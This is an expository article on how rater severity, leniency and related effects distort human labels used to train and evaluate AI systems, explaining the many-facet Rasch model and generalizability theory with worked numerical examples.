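# Rater severity and leniency in human preference and red-team labelling

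## Rater severity and the labels it affects

Rater severity is a person's tendency to give lower scores than other people would give the same things. Leniency is the opposite tendency. Researchers in educational testing have studied both for decades, because examiners differ in how generously they mark essays, and a candidate's grade should not depend on who marked the essay. The same problem arises when people label the outputs of AI systems. For example, one labeller may give most responses 6 out of 7 while another gives the same responses 4, or two labellers may disagree about whether a crude joke is harmful. Anyone who averages such labels without checking who gave them can mistake a difference between two labellers for a difference between two systems.

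The thing that a rater labels is an item: a single response, a whole conversation, or an attempt to make a model misbehave. Each question on the rating form, such as how accurate or how harmful the item is, is a criterion. (Many psychometric papers use "item" for the question instead.)

### The labels and their uses

The simplest label is a score on a scale, such as a rating from 1 to 7 for a summary's accuracy. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists several ways developers now rely on human labels, including fine-tuning, training and checking language models that act as judges, and measuring quality directly. Some evaluations reduce the score to a yes or no. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects, people compare every deliverable with a professional's and decide whether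 it is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

A rater can also choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such choices are normally used in training. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then fine-tune the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Such choices are also used to rank finished models. Visitors to the website Arena vote between two answers, and Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, according to its *FAQ*. In June, Arena (2026) reported a total of more than 82 million votes. It was still using votes to rank the newest models in the last week of November, according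 to the weekly table in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

Safety testers judge whether an output is harmful or whether an attack worked. In red teaming, people or programs try to draw harmful output from a model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* Sixty-six of them reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Only 13 used human annotation, while 39 used classifiers and 35 used language models as judges. Human labels are also used to check those automated evaluators. For Wan and colleagues' own comparison, the first author alone labelled 1,040 responses for this purpose. They acknowledge that other annotators could have labelled some responses differently. With only one annotator, there is no way to measure how strict that person was.

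An attack success rate depends heavily on how harmful a response must be to count as a success. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of scores, which one language-model judge had given on a 1–5 harm scale. The success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the maximum score counted. Two people whose thresholds for harm differ by a category or two would produce the same kind of gap.

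### Rater effects and random error

Severity is one of several rater effects, which are patterns that a rater repeats from item to item. Centrality is the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such a rater may be neither harsh nor generous on average, but gives good and bad items scores that are too close together. Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of an item affects the score on every criterion, so that a fluent answer also gets high marks for accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines halo as a correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the real structure of ability explains. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers rated either one criterion at a time or several together. Scores varied less when they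 rated several together, probably because of halo.

Random error has no such pattern. A tired rater misreads one response and scores it too low, then overlooks a mistake in the next and scores it too high. In the simplest description,

score = item quality − rater severity + random error,

where the errors average out to zero over many items. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and that a rater is 0.6 points harsher than the norm. After 4 items the error in the rater's average is typically about 0.5 points. After 100 items it is 0.1, and after 10,000 it is 0.01. The severity is still 0.6. Collecting more labels from the same person therefore produces a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number. More raters do help: if severities vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average severity of nine raters drawn at random varies with a standard deviation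 of only 0.2.

Annotators who are inconsistent can also be biased. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, mean harm ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would change the results somewhat, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency was skewed in one direction.

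An estimate of a rater's severity does not explain why the rater is severe or lenient. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) surveyed work on labelling online toxicity. They distinguish disagreement that would shrink if raters had more context, expertise or time from disagreement that would remain because people hold different beliefs about what is toxic. Either source of disagreement can make a rater severe or lenient. Severity may also matter more in AI work than in large examinations. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies employ very large pools of trained raters, among whom some research has found few large rater effects. They note that AI developers often hire smaller pools of crowdworkers or temporary experts, in which a few unusual raters can shift the labels.

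The word "severe" comes from marking, where a severe rater gives low scores. On a harm scale, low scores mean less harm, so most people would call the same rater lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, analysed ratings of hateful comments with Rasch models, the family of measurement models in which severity has its technical meaning. Higher categories on their scale mean more hatred, so a rater with higher severity is *less* likely to call a comment hateful. "Flagging threshold" is a safer name for severity on such a scale, because a rater with a high flagging threshold labels fewer items as harmful.

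### Two systems, two raters

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and each system's responses deserve an average score of 5.0 on a 7-point scale. A lenient rater scores 0.6 points too high and a severe rater 0.6 points too low. Each system's average score then depends on who rates its responses.

| Who scores the responses | Average of A | Average of B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
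| Lenient rater scores A, severe rater scores B | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Lenient rater scores 70% of A and 30% of B, severe rater the rest | 5.24 | 4.76 | 0.48 |
| Both raters score all of A and B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The false difference is the 1.2-point gap between the raters multiplied by the difference between the two systems in the share of responses the lenient rater scored. When both raters score both systems, the shares are equal and the severities cancel. Collecting more responses would not change any row of the table.

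The cancellation protects the comparison between systems, but the scores themselves still depend on who the raters are. Another pair of raters might have given both systems 4.3. That hardly matters to a developer choosing between A and B, but it matters a good deal when the result is an absolute figure, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The cancellation also requires each rater to be equally severe towards both systems. A rater who dislikes A's bullet points and is harsher only on A will distort the comparison, even if they score every output from both systems.

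*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied when 148 three-person teams could consult a language model during a product-design task. Four raters, who did not know what access each team had, scored the creativity of every proposal. Their average scores were 3.05, 4.19, 5.10 and 5.36, a gap of 2.31 points between the harshest and the most generous. That gap is far larger than the experiment's main result, in which teams that had the model while searching for ideas scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it only while selecting them.

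Every rater scored every submission, so differences in severity did not affect the comparison between early-access and late-access teams. Huang and colleagues estimated the four raters' severities at −1.37, −0.24, 0.67 and 0.94, with negative numbers marking harsher raters, the reverse of the usual convention. Adjusting for severity left the team scores unchanged. When any one rater was left out, the gap between the two groups was between 0.30 and 0.42 points. If the harshest rater had scored only the early-access teams and the most generous only the late-access teams, the raw averages would have put the early-access teams roughly two points behind.

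The raters differed in severity and also in which proposals they judged better. One rater scored proposals made with early access to the model only 0.12 standard deviations higher on average than those made without access, while the other three scored them 0.62 to 0.88 higher. Adding a constant to that rater's scores would correct for severity but would not remove this disagreement.

### Crossed, nested and sparse designs

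Huang and colleagues used a crossed design, in which every rater rates every item. In a nested design, each item or group of items has its own raters. One of the human-preference datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is close to nested, because most comparisons have one labeller and a small subset have several. Scores from a fully nested design cannot by themselves separate a rater's severity from the quality of the items. If all of a rater's items were half a point better and the rater were half a point more severe, the expected scores would be the same.

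Large collections of AI labels rarely use a crossed design, in which every annotator judges every item, because it requires so many judgements. MultiPref, a preference dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, so a crossed design would take about 2.4 million judgements. The dataset has four per comparison, or just under 42,000, which means fewer than 2% of the annotators saw any given comparison. In a sparse design like this, how well raters' severities can be compared depends on how their items overlap. Chains of shared items between raters, a property known as connectivity, make the comparison possible. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that several ratings per item are not enough if one group of raters scores items that nobody outside the group sees.

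### Correlation, agreement and correction

Researchers usually check their raters with a coefficient, and the common coefficients treat severity in opposite ways. Pearson's correlation measures each score from the rater's own average, so a constant difference between two raters doesn't affect the result. If one rater gives four items 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a second gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is 1. It is still 1 if the second rater gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

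Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used coefficient of agreement, does count the difference. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where, for numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the average squared difference between ratings paired without regard to item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance pairing would give. In the example, alpha is 0.71 when the second rater is one point harsher and 0.22 when the gap is two points, although the two raters order the items identically. Random scatter could produce the same values with no difference in severity at all, so a low alpha does not reveal which problem the data have.

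In Huang and colleagues' data, alpha for the team scores was 0.03, close to chance, while the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. The labels would look nearly worthless from alpha alone, but the correlations do not reflect a gap of more than two points between raters. A high alpha does not guarantee good labels either. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments on the criteria of a hate-speech questionnaire. Alpha reached 0.758 on the violence criterion, but the estimated boundaries between neighbouring answer categories were out of order, a sign that the models were not using the categories as steps on a single scale.

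A rater can also rank systems well but badly misjudge how well they perform in absolute terms. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match the 3.3% of projects that people had accepted from earlier models. On newer models, its ranking still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.33%. The judge had become more lenient relative to people as the systems changed. The Center concluded that it could track relative progress but could not replace human evaluation of absolute capability.

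Correlation and alpha each condense many ratings into one number, which does not correct any item's score or show which rater is harsh or by how much. Subtracting each rater's own average corrects for severity when comparing items in a crossed design. In a sparse design, it can overrate weak responses, because a rater who happened to receive them will have a low average even without being harsh. A sound correction has to estimate rater severity and item quality together.

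## The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) estimates item quality and rater severity from the same set of ratings. A facet is a source of variation in the ratings, such as the items, the raters or the criteria. John Michael Linacre introduced the model in 1989, extending a model for right-or-wrong test answers that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had published in 1960. Linacre also wrote Facets, a widely used program for fitting the MFRM. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* counted about 500 serious uses of the program by March 2009, most of them in medicine. Linacre attributes this to medical examiners acting as independent experts, each with their own standard, whereas schools want essay markers to act as interchangeable "scoring machines".

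### From yes or no to ordered categories

Suppose a rater decides whether a response is acceptable, and P is the probability of a yes. The simplest version of the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ_i − ρ_r,

where θ_i is the quality of item i and ρ_r is the severity of rater r. The logarithm is the natural one, so the left-hand side is the log of the odds, and its unit is the logit. If quality equals severity, the chance of a yes is 50%. It rises to 73% if quality is one logit higher and to 88% if it is two logits higher.

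Most rating forms have several criteria and more than two categories. The full model compares each category with the one below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_c − τ_k.

Here P_k is the probability that rater r gives item i category k on criterion c, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next category down. The criterion's difficulty, δ_c, is higher when good scores on that criterion are rare. The threshold τ_k is the point at which categories k and k−1 are equally likely, after accounting for the other terms. A scale with categories 0, 1 and 2 has two thresholds. On a harm scale, θ_i is the harmfulness of the item and ρ_r is the rater's flagging threshold.

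For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, the criterion has difficulty 0 and the item has quality 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, quality minus severity is 1.5. The log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5, and the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Exponentiating the running totals of these log-odds gives categories 0, 1 and 2 relative weights of 1, e^2.5 = 12.2 and e^3 = 20.1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

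| Rater's severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 1.57 |
| 0 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |
| +1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.79 |

The lenient and severe raters are 2 logits apart, which makes a difference of 0.78 points for this item. For an excellent item with a quality of 4, the same gap makes a difference of only about 0.1 points, because both raters nearly always give the top score. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each rater's scores therefore over-corrects near the ends of the scale.

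### Why severity and quality can be separated

Raters A and B each answer yes or no for the same item. Consider only the items on which they disagree. In the two-category model, the probability that A says yes and B says no, divided by the probability of the reverse, is

e^(θ_i − ρ_A) / e^(θ_i − ρ_B) = e^(ρ_B − ρ_A).

The quality of the item cancels out. If A and B disagree about 40 items, and A says yes to 30 of them, the estimated odds are 3 to 1 and B is about 1.1 logits more severe (the natural logarithm of 3), whether the items were mostly good or mostly bad. Rasch theorists call this property specific objectivity, or measurement invariance. Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a standard introduction to the method, that the property holds only as far as the data fit the model. It also requires connectivity between the raters.

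The cancellation is possible because total scores are "sufficient statistics" in this model: once the total is known, the individual scores contain no further information about the quantity being estimated. An item's total is sufficient for its quality, a rater's total for their severity and a criterion's total for its difficulty. Two items scored by the same raters on the same criteria therefore have the same estimated quality if their totals are equal. Suppose a rater of severity −1 gives an item 2 and a rater of severity +1 gives it 0. If they had given 0 and 2 instead, the item's estimated quality would be the same. The model makes that second pattern about 55 times less likely, which would affect the fit statistics.

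In a sparse design, where raters score different items, the model compares each rater's total with the total expected from a rater of a given severity on the same items.

The model also needs a zero point. Adding 1 to every item's quality and every rater's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone cannot determine where zero lies. Eckes sets the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, makes the thresholds sum to zero, and lets the average quality of the candidates vary. Some analysts instead leave the average severity free and assume a distribution for ability, as in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*. With either choice, the model cannot detect whether the whole pool of raters is too lenient. To check this, the Council of Europe chapter recommends using benchmark ratings or including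 some raters whose severity is known.

### Estimation when there are few ratings

The Facets program uses joint maximum likelihood, which treats each item's quality and each rater's severity as a separate unknown. It starts from rough values, calculates the expected total for each item and rater, and adjusts the values until the expected and observed totals match. It uses only the observed ratings, so nobody has to fill in missing ones.

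Joint estimation has two weaknesses when ratings are few. A rater who says yes to all four of their items has no finite severity estimate, because an even more lenient value always fits slightly better. Joint estimation can also overestimate differences between raters. In the example with 40 disagreements, it would put B's severity 2.2 logits above A's, exactly twice the correct difference. This error arises because the method estimates a separate quality for each item from only two ratings. Collecting more ratings per item reduces the error, but collecting more items does not remove it. Items in AI labelling often have only two or three ratings, so the error matters more there than for a panel of ten judges.

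Marginal maximum likelihood avoids estimating each item's quality separately. The analyst assumes that the qualities follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it while estimating the severities. If the assumption is about right, the doubling disappears, but a rater who says yes to everything still has no finite severity estimate. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that real distributions can be skewed or have several peaks, so they estimate the shape from the data instead of assuming it.

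Bayesian estimation adds a prior distribution for the severities as well. Suppose a rater says yes to four items of quality 0, and the prior for severity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable severity is then about −1.0. After yes ratings on 40 such items, it is about −2.6. The severity estimate for a rater with few ratings thus stays close to the average until the evidence is strong. This prevents extreme corrections, but it also undercorrects the scores given by a new rater who really is harsh. The prior matters less as ratings accumulate, as Uto (2022) notes of his own model in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*.

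The Council of Europe chapter cites Linacre's rule of thumb that useful estimates need at least 30 observations for each rater or other element and at least 10 for each category. In the chapter's data, the standard error of the severity estimate was 0.15 logits for a rater with 204 ratings and 0.30 logits for a rater with 60.

### From ratings to an adjusted score

Once the severities are known, an item's quality can be estimated from its ratings. Suppose two raters of severity +1 each give an item a 1 on the scale from 0 to 2 used above. The item's estimated quality is 1, because two such raters would be expected to give an item of that quality a total of 2. A rater of average severity would be expected to give it 1.40, which is the item's "fair average", or adjusted score. If two raters of severity −1 each give another item a 1, its estimated quality is −1 and its fair average is 0.60.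 The two items have the same raw average, but their adjusted scores differ by 0.8 points.

Adjusting for rater severity does not make two ratings more informative. Each of these quality estimates has a standard error of about 1.1 logits, even if the severities are known exactly.

Eckes's real example comes from TestDaF, an examination in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored essays on three criteria, using a four-level scale numbered 2 to 5. Usually two raters scored each candidate. Estimated severities ran from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a range about a third as wide as that of the candidates' abilities. On the rating scale, the most severe rater had a fair average of 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23.

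Raw averages would have hidden some of these differences. Raters 10 and 14 had nearly the same raw averages (3.48 and 3.45), but their severities were −1.02 and 1.83, and their fair averages were 3.94 and 3.15. Rater 10 was lenient but marked weaker essays. Agreement between raters was no better a guide to severity. The two most severe raters, 13 and 16, agreed well with each other because both were harsh.

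Those two happened to mark the same candidate, whose raw average was 4.33 and whose fair average was 4.84, enough to move from level 4 to the top level. Another candidate's score barely changed because one rater was very severe and the other very lenient. Raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96, but adjustment would have changed the final level of 53 candidates, about one in six, lowering 41 and raising 12. A high correlation between raw and adjusted scores therefore doesn't justify skipping the adjustment when a cutoff decides the result.

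### Infit and outfit

The adjustment assumes that a rater's severity is stable. Fit statistics compare each rating with what the model predicts for that rater and item. If x is the rating, e the expected score and w the variance of the score under the model, the standardized residual is

z = (x − e) / √w.

In the worked example, a 0 from the lenient rater (z = −2.9) is more surprising than a 2 from the severe rater (z = 1.9).

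Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's ratings. Infit weights each z² by w, which is the same as dividing the sum of (x − e)² by the sum of w. Both should be close to 1. A single bizarre rating can raise outfit sharply. Suppose 19 of a rater's ratings each have a variance of 0.4 and a z² of 1, and the rater then gives a 0 to an outstanding item with an expected score of 1.95 and a variance of 0.05. Outfit rises to about 4.8, but infit rises only to about 1.5. Analysts usually give infit more weight because one misclick can greatly inflate outfit.

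Values well above 1 mean that a rater is more erratic than the model predicts. Linacre regards values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful for measurement, and other researchers prefer limits of about 0.7 and 1.3. Most of the TestDaF raters fell within the narrower limits, including those who were very harsh or very lenient. This is expected, because a consistently harsh rater fits the model, and the harshness can be corrected for. The Council of Europe chapter quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara's advice that training should aim to make each rater self-consistent and accept that raters will differ in severity.

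Fit values well below 1 are harder to interpret because they may come from centrality, halo, or two raters who consult each other before scoring. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, warn against treating low fit values as a direct measure of centrality, because halo, inaccuracy and the distribution of the scores also affect them.

### Separation reliability

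Estimated severities would differ somewhat even if all raters were equally severe, because every estimate contains error. Separation reliability is the share of the variance in estimated severities that is not due to this error:

R = (observed variance − average error variance) / observed variance.

For the TestDaF raters, R was 0.98, which means that they reliably differed in severity. A value near 0 would mean that their estimated severities differed by no more than chance. The name misleads many readers because a high value is desirable for ordinary inter-rater reliability.

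R also depends on the amount of data. If the true severities have a standard deviation of only 0.1 logits and the standard errors are 0.02, R is 0.96, although such small differences would hardly change any score. The chi-square test of equal severities, usually reported with R, has the same weakness. The range of the severities in logits, or of the raters' fair averages in points, is a better guide to whether severity matters in practice.

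### Disordered thresholds

Thresholds normally rise with the categories. In the TestDaF data they were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70, so each level was the most likely over some range of ability. When thresholds are out of order, at least one category is never the most likely. If the thresholds in the worked example were 1 and −1 instead of −1 and 1, the chance of a middle score would never exceed 16% for any item, compared with a maximum of 58% in the normal order.

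Many analysts treat disordered thresholds as proof that a scale has failed, and they were the warning sign in Sachdeva and Boudol's ratings by language models. The Council of Europe chapter describes them as a sign of a malfunctioning scale, but notes that the mathematics of the model does not require ordered thresholds. Raters may have misunderstood the middle category, or it may cover a narrow range, as "borderline" does on many safety forms. Analysts can also check whether the average quality of the items rises from one category to the next. If it does, the categories still carry information about order, even though one of them is seldom used.

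### Centrality and rater-specific thresholds

The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it cannot represent a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. A common extension estimates separate thresholds for each rater, replacing τ_k with τ_rk. The three raters below all have a severity of 0 and differ only in their thresholds.

| Rater's thresholds | Chance of a middle score, item of quality 0.5 | Expected score, item of quality −2 | Expected score, item of quality 2 |
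|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 36% | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| −1 and 1 | 55% | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| −2 and 2 | 77% | 0.51 | 1.49 |

Wide spacing therefore indicates centrality, and narrow spacing indicates a preference for the extremes. This is easy to get backwards because a central rater's scores are bunched together. Eckes and Jin likewise explain that a central rater puts a wide range of performances into the middle categories, which pushes the lower thresholds down and the upper ones up. Researchers often use the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as an index of centrality for this reason.

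That index ignores the order of the thresholds, however, and wide spacing indicates a central rater only when the thresholds ascend. *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* (Uto and Ueno) reports an experiment in which one rater was told to give more than half of the essays either a 1 or a 5 on a five-point scale. The rater's estimated thresholds were 1.68, 0.50, −0.32 and −1.86. These are widely spaced but descend, so the standard deviation alone would suggest a central rater, even though this one favoured the extremes.

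Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires many ratings, because each rater needs enough observations in every category. A model with fewer parameters, which Eckes and Jin take from Jin and Wang, multiplies the common thresholds by one number per rater, with values above 1 indicating centrality and values below 1 indicating extremity. In Jin and Wang's simulations, ignoring differences in centrality biased the estimates, while modelling centrality when there was none did little harm. When Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of writing scores, severity and centrality were moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other, and centrality affected the ranking of the candidates.

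A rater can also be unusually strict at just one threshold between adjacent scores. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, presented at a conference in April 2026, adds a term to the model for each combination of rater and threshold. In its simulation and real data, rater differences at individual thresholds changed pass–fail decisions. A safety team that counts every score of 3 or more as a successful attack has the same reason to care most about the threshold between 2 and 3.

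### Severity that varies between criteria or systems

Someone who labels AI responses may be strict about accuracy and relaxed about style. To allow for this, analysts add an interaction term φ_rc, the extra severity of rater r on criterion c:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_c − φ_rc − τ_k.

The TestDaF data had 54 combinations of rater and criterion. In 10 of them (19%), the interaction was at least twice its standard error, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Only 4% of the combinations of rater and *candidate* reached that threshold, but with about three ratings per combination, the test could detect only large effects. Raters therefore differ in how strictly they judge each criterion, which their overall severities don't show. If a rater is strict only about accuracy, using their overall severity to correct an accuracy score would give the wrong result.

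The analyst must also decide whether the interactions should change the scores. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* describes both options. Facets can estimate the main terms first, hold them fixed and then report the interactions as a diagnosis, or it can estimate everything together, so that the interactions also change the estimates of quality.

A similar term for rater and system would detect the rater from the earlier example who is harsher only on system A. But if *all* the raters are harsher on A than it deserves, the model's estimate of A's quality will be too low. The Council of Europe chapter discusses the same limit for bias by gender. A researcher can count an average difference between groups as bias only if other evidence already shows how large the real difference should be.

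### Raters who differ in consistency

Rasch models also assume that every rater responds equally strongly to quality. Uto and Ueno drop this assumption by multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by a consistency parameter for each rater and a similar parameter for each task. A rater with low consistency gives scores that depend less on quality and more on chance. Their model also includes separate thresholds for each rater.

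To test the generalized model, Uto and Ueno asked 34 university students to write four essays each and to mark one another's. They then repeatedly estimated the students' abilities from small random subsets of the marks and checked how well the estimates agreed. With five marks per student, the estimates from different subsets correlated at 0.597 using simple averages, 0.617 using the Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds and 0.651 using the generalized model. With ten marks, the correlations were 0.723, 0.764 and 0.774. These gains are modest and may be slightly overstated, because Uto and Ueno estimated the raters' characteristics from the full dataset, including marks they later left out of the subsets.

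Ten additional raters followed special instructions. The estimates correctly identified the two told to mark harshly and the one told to mark generously. Three others had to mark each essay after reading it for no more than 15 seconds. Uto and Ueno expected these three to be inconsistent, but their estimated consistency was not low. A careless rater can evidently look consistent, perhaps because first impressions of an essay agree well with more careful judgements.

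Consistency is also harder to estimate than severity. In simulations where five raters each gave 90 ratings, the typical error was 0.09 for severity, 0.39 for consistency and 0.34 for the thresholds. A team with only a few dozen ratings per rater may be able to estimate severity but little else.

### Severity drift and the effect of order

Raters may grow harsher or more lenient as they work, which researchers call severity drift. The simplest extension adds a term for each time period, but this captures only the average change across all raters. Other models estimate each rater's severity independently in each period. Uto instead models a rater's severity in each period as their severity in the previous period plus a random change. The model estimates the typical size of this change for each rater, which measures how much that rater drifts. Each period needs fewer ratings because the estimates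 also draw on ratings from neighbouring periods.

Drift in a rater's severity can look like a difference between systems. If a rater labels all of system A's responses in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, and grows harsher during the day, B will get lower ratings than it would have in the morning. Shuffling the order of the responses prevents this more reliably than any later correction.

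The model that Mignemi and colleagues published in October 2026 goes further by using the exact order in which each rater saw the items. It lets a rater's severity towards one item depend on the quality of the item just before it, so an average response may be rated lower after an excellent one. It also lets raters become better or worse at telling good items from bad as they proceed. They applied the model to ratings from 100 people, who each smelled 10 of 58 odours and rated them on criteria such as pleasantness and familiarity. Raters' ability to tell odours apart rose from about 0.86 times its average level at the first odour to 1.10 times around the eighth or ninth. The effect of the previous odour was less clear, because even the large estimates for some raters had 95% intervals that included zero.

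Mignemi and colleagues compared the models by WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy (lower is better). A generalized model like Uto and Ueno's scored 11,158.7, the new model without its order effects scored 9,659.8, and the complete model scored 9,646.0. In this dataset, nearly all of the improvement therefore came from terms unrelated to order, such as those that let a rater's severity vary from one odour to another. The order effects improved the score by about 14 points, while changing the assumed distribution of the odours' qualities moved it by 10 to 22.

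### Many raters, one response

The standard model treats ratings as independent once quality, severity and the other terms are known. If 100 raters give one response a low score for accuracy because they all notice the same wrong date, the model counts that single flaw as 100 separate indications of low overall quality, and its standard error is too small. Patz et al. (2002) developed the hierarchical rater model, which places an "ideal rating" between the quality of the work and the scores raters give. Adding raters then makes the estimate of the ideal rating more precise, but cannot remove the uncertainty about quality that comes from having few criteria or tasks. Mignemi and colleagues achieve much the same with an extra term for each item on each criterion. Uto and Ueno object that the number of ideal ratings grows with the number of items and tasks, which makes the hierarchical model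 hard to estimate accurately.

### Should the data fit the model?

Psychometricians disagree about these extensions. Statisticians usually treat a model that does not fit the data as a poor one and change it. In the Winsteps guide, Linacre argues for keeping the Rasch model because only it turns ordered categories into a linear measure, so ratings that do not fit it distort the measurement. He accepts that misfit may reveal something important, such as a wrong scoring key or a bored participant, but he would deal with that cause and leave the model unchanged.

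A practical argument also supports this position. In a Rasch model, one rater's point counts as much as another's, and severity cancels out of comparisons. A consistency parameter breaks both properties because it weights each score in proportion to the rater's consistency. Among Uto and Ueno's student raters, the estimates ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so one student's marks counted nearly four times as much as another's. That would be hard to defend to the person whose essay was marked. The low weight may also be undeserved. If one rater cares about honesty while the others reward fluency, that rater will look inconsistent in a model with only one dimension of quality, and their scores will count for less.

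Real raters differ in consistency and in how they use the scale, and ignoring this can measurably reduce accuracy. In one of Uto and Ueno's simulations, 60% of the raters had half of their ratings replaced at random. The typical error in ability was 0.26 with the Rasch model and 0.18 with the generalized one. When 20% of the raters overused certain categories instead, the Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.125 against 0.129. Uto and Ueno acknowledge that extra parameters help only if the better fit removes more error than is added by having less data for each parameter.

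Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the ratings are for. A strict model exposes misfit, which someone designing a rating form or training raters can act on by rewriting a criterion or talking to the rater. Someone who has inherited a finished dataset can do neither, and discarding the ratings that do not fit would mean deciding whose judgement to exclude. In that case, it is sensible to start with the simple model and add terms where the residuals show a clear pattern and each rater has given enough ratings to estimate them.

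## Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory (G theory) is a method for dividing the variation in ratings among its sources, such as items and raters, and predicting how reliable the ratings would be under another design. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace the first full account to a 1972 book by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues, although others had applied analysis of variance to test scores since the 1930s. A G theory analysis produces one number for how much severity varies between raters, rather than a severity for each rater as an MFRM analysis does. That number also applies to raters who have not yet been hired.

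### Variance components

Suppose every rater scores every item once. The score that rater r gives item i is

X_ir = μ + a_i + b_r + e_ir.

Here μ is the grand mean, the average over all possible items and raters. The item effect a_i is item i's average over all possible raters minus μ. The rater effect b_r is rater r's average over all possible items minus μ, so it is negative for a severe rater. The residual e_ir is the remainder, which combines rater r's particular opinion of item i with random error. Only repeated ratings of the same item by the same rater could separate the two.

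If the items and raters are random samples and the effects are uncorrelated, the variances add up:

variance of a single rating = σ²_i + σ²_r + σ²_e.

Each term on the right is a variance component. For example, if the item variance is 0.50, the rater variance is 0.30 and the residual variance is 0.70, the total variance is 1.50. Differences in severity then make up a fifth of the total, and raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.55 points.

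Analysis of variance provides the estimates. With n_i items and n_r raters, first average the ratings of each item. Every item has the same raters, so severity shifts all the item averages equally and does not make them differ. They differ because the items differ and because the residuals do not average out completely, so their expected variance is σ²_i + σ²_e/n_r. Multiplying by n_r gives the expected "mean square" for items. The same reasoning applies to the raters' averages, and the residual mean square comes from what is left after removing both sets of averages:

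E(MS_i) = σ²_e + n_r σ²_i

E(MS_r) = σ²_e + n_i σ²_r

E(MS_e) = σ²_e

The analyst sets the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solves for the variance components. If three raters score 100 items and the mean squares are 2.20 for items, 30.70 for raters and 0.70 for the residual, the item variance is (2.20 − 0.70)/3 = 0.50 and the rater variance is (30.70 − 0.70)/100 = 0.30.

The rater variance in this example is estimated from only three raters. If severities follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 12, and labelling another 10,000 items would barely narrow it. With a single rater, nobody can estimate the rater variance. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one". Wan and colleagues' red-teaming comparison has this problem because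 it used a single annotator.

### Reliability for ranking and for absolute scores

Whether severity counts as error depends on the use of the scores. Suppose a developer averages three raters' scores for each response and wants to know which responses are better. If the same three people scored everything, their severity moves all the averages together and leaves the ranking alone. Only the residual causes error, which G theorists call relative error. The generalizability coefficient, the measure of reliability for ranking, is

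Eρ² = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_e/n_r).

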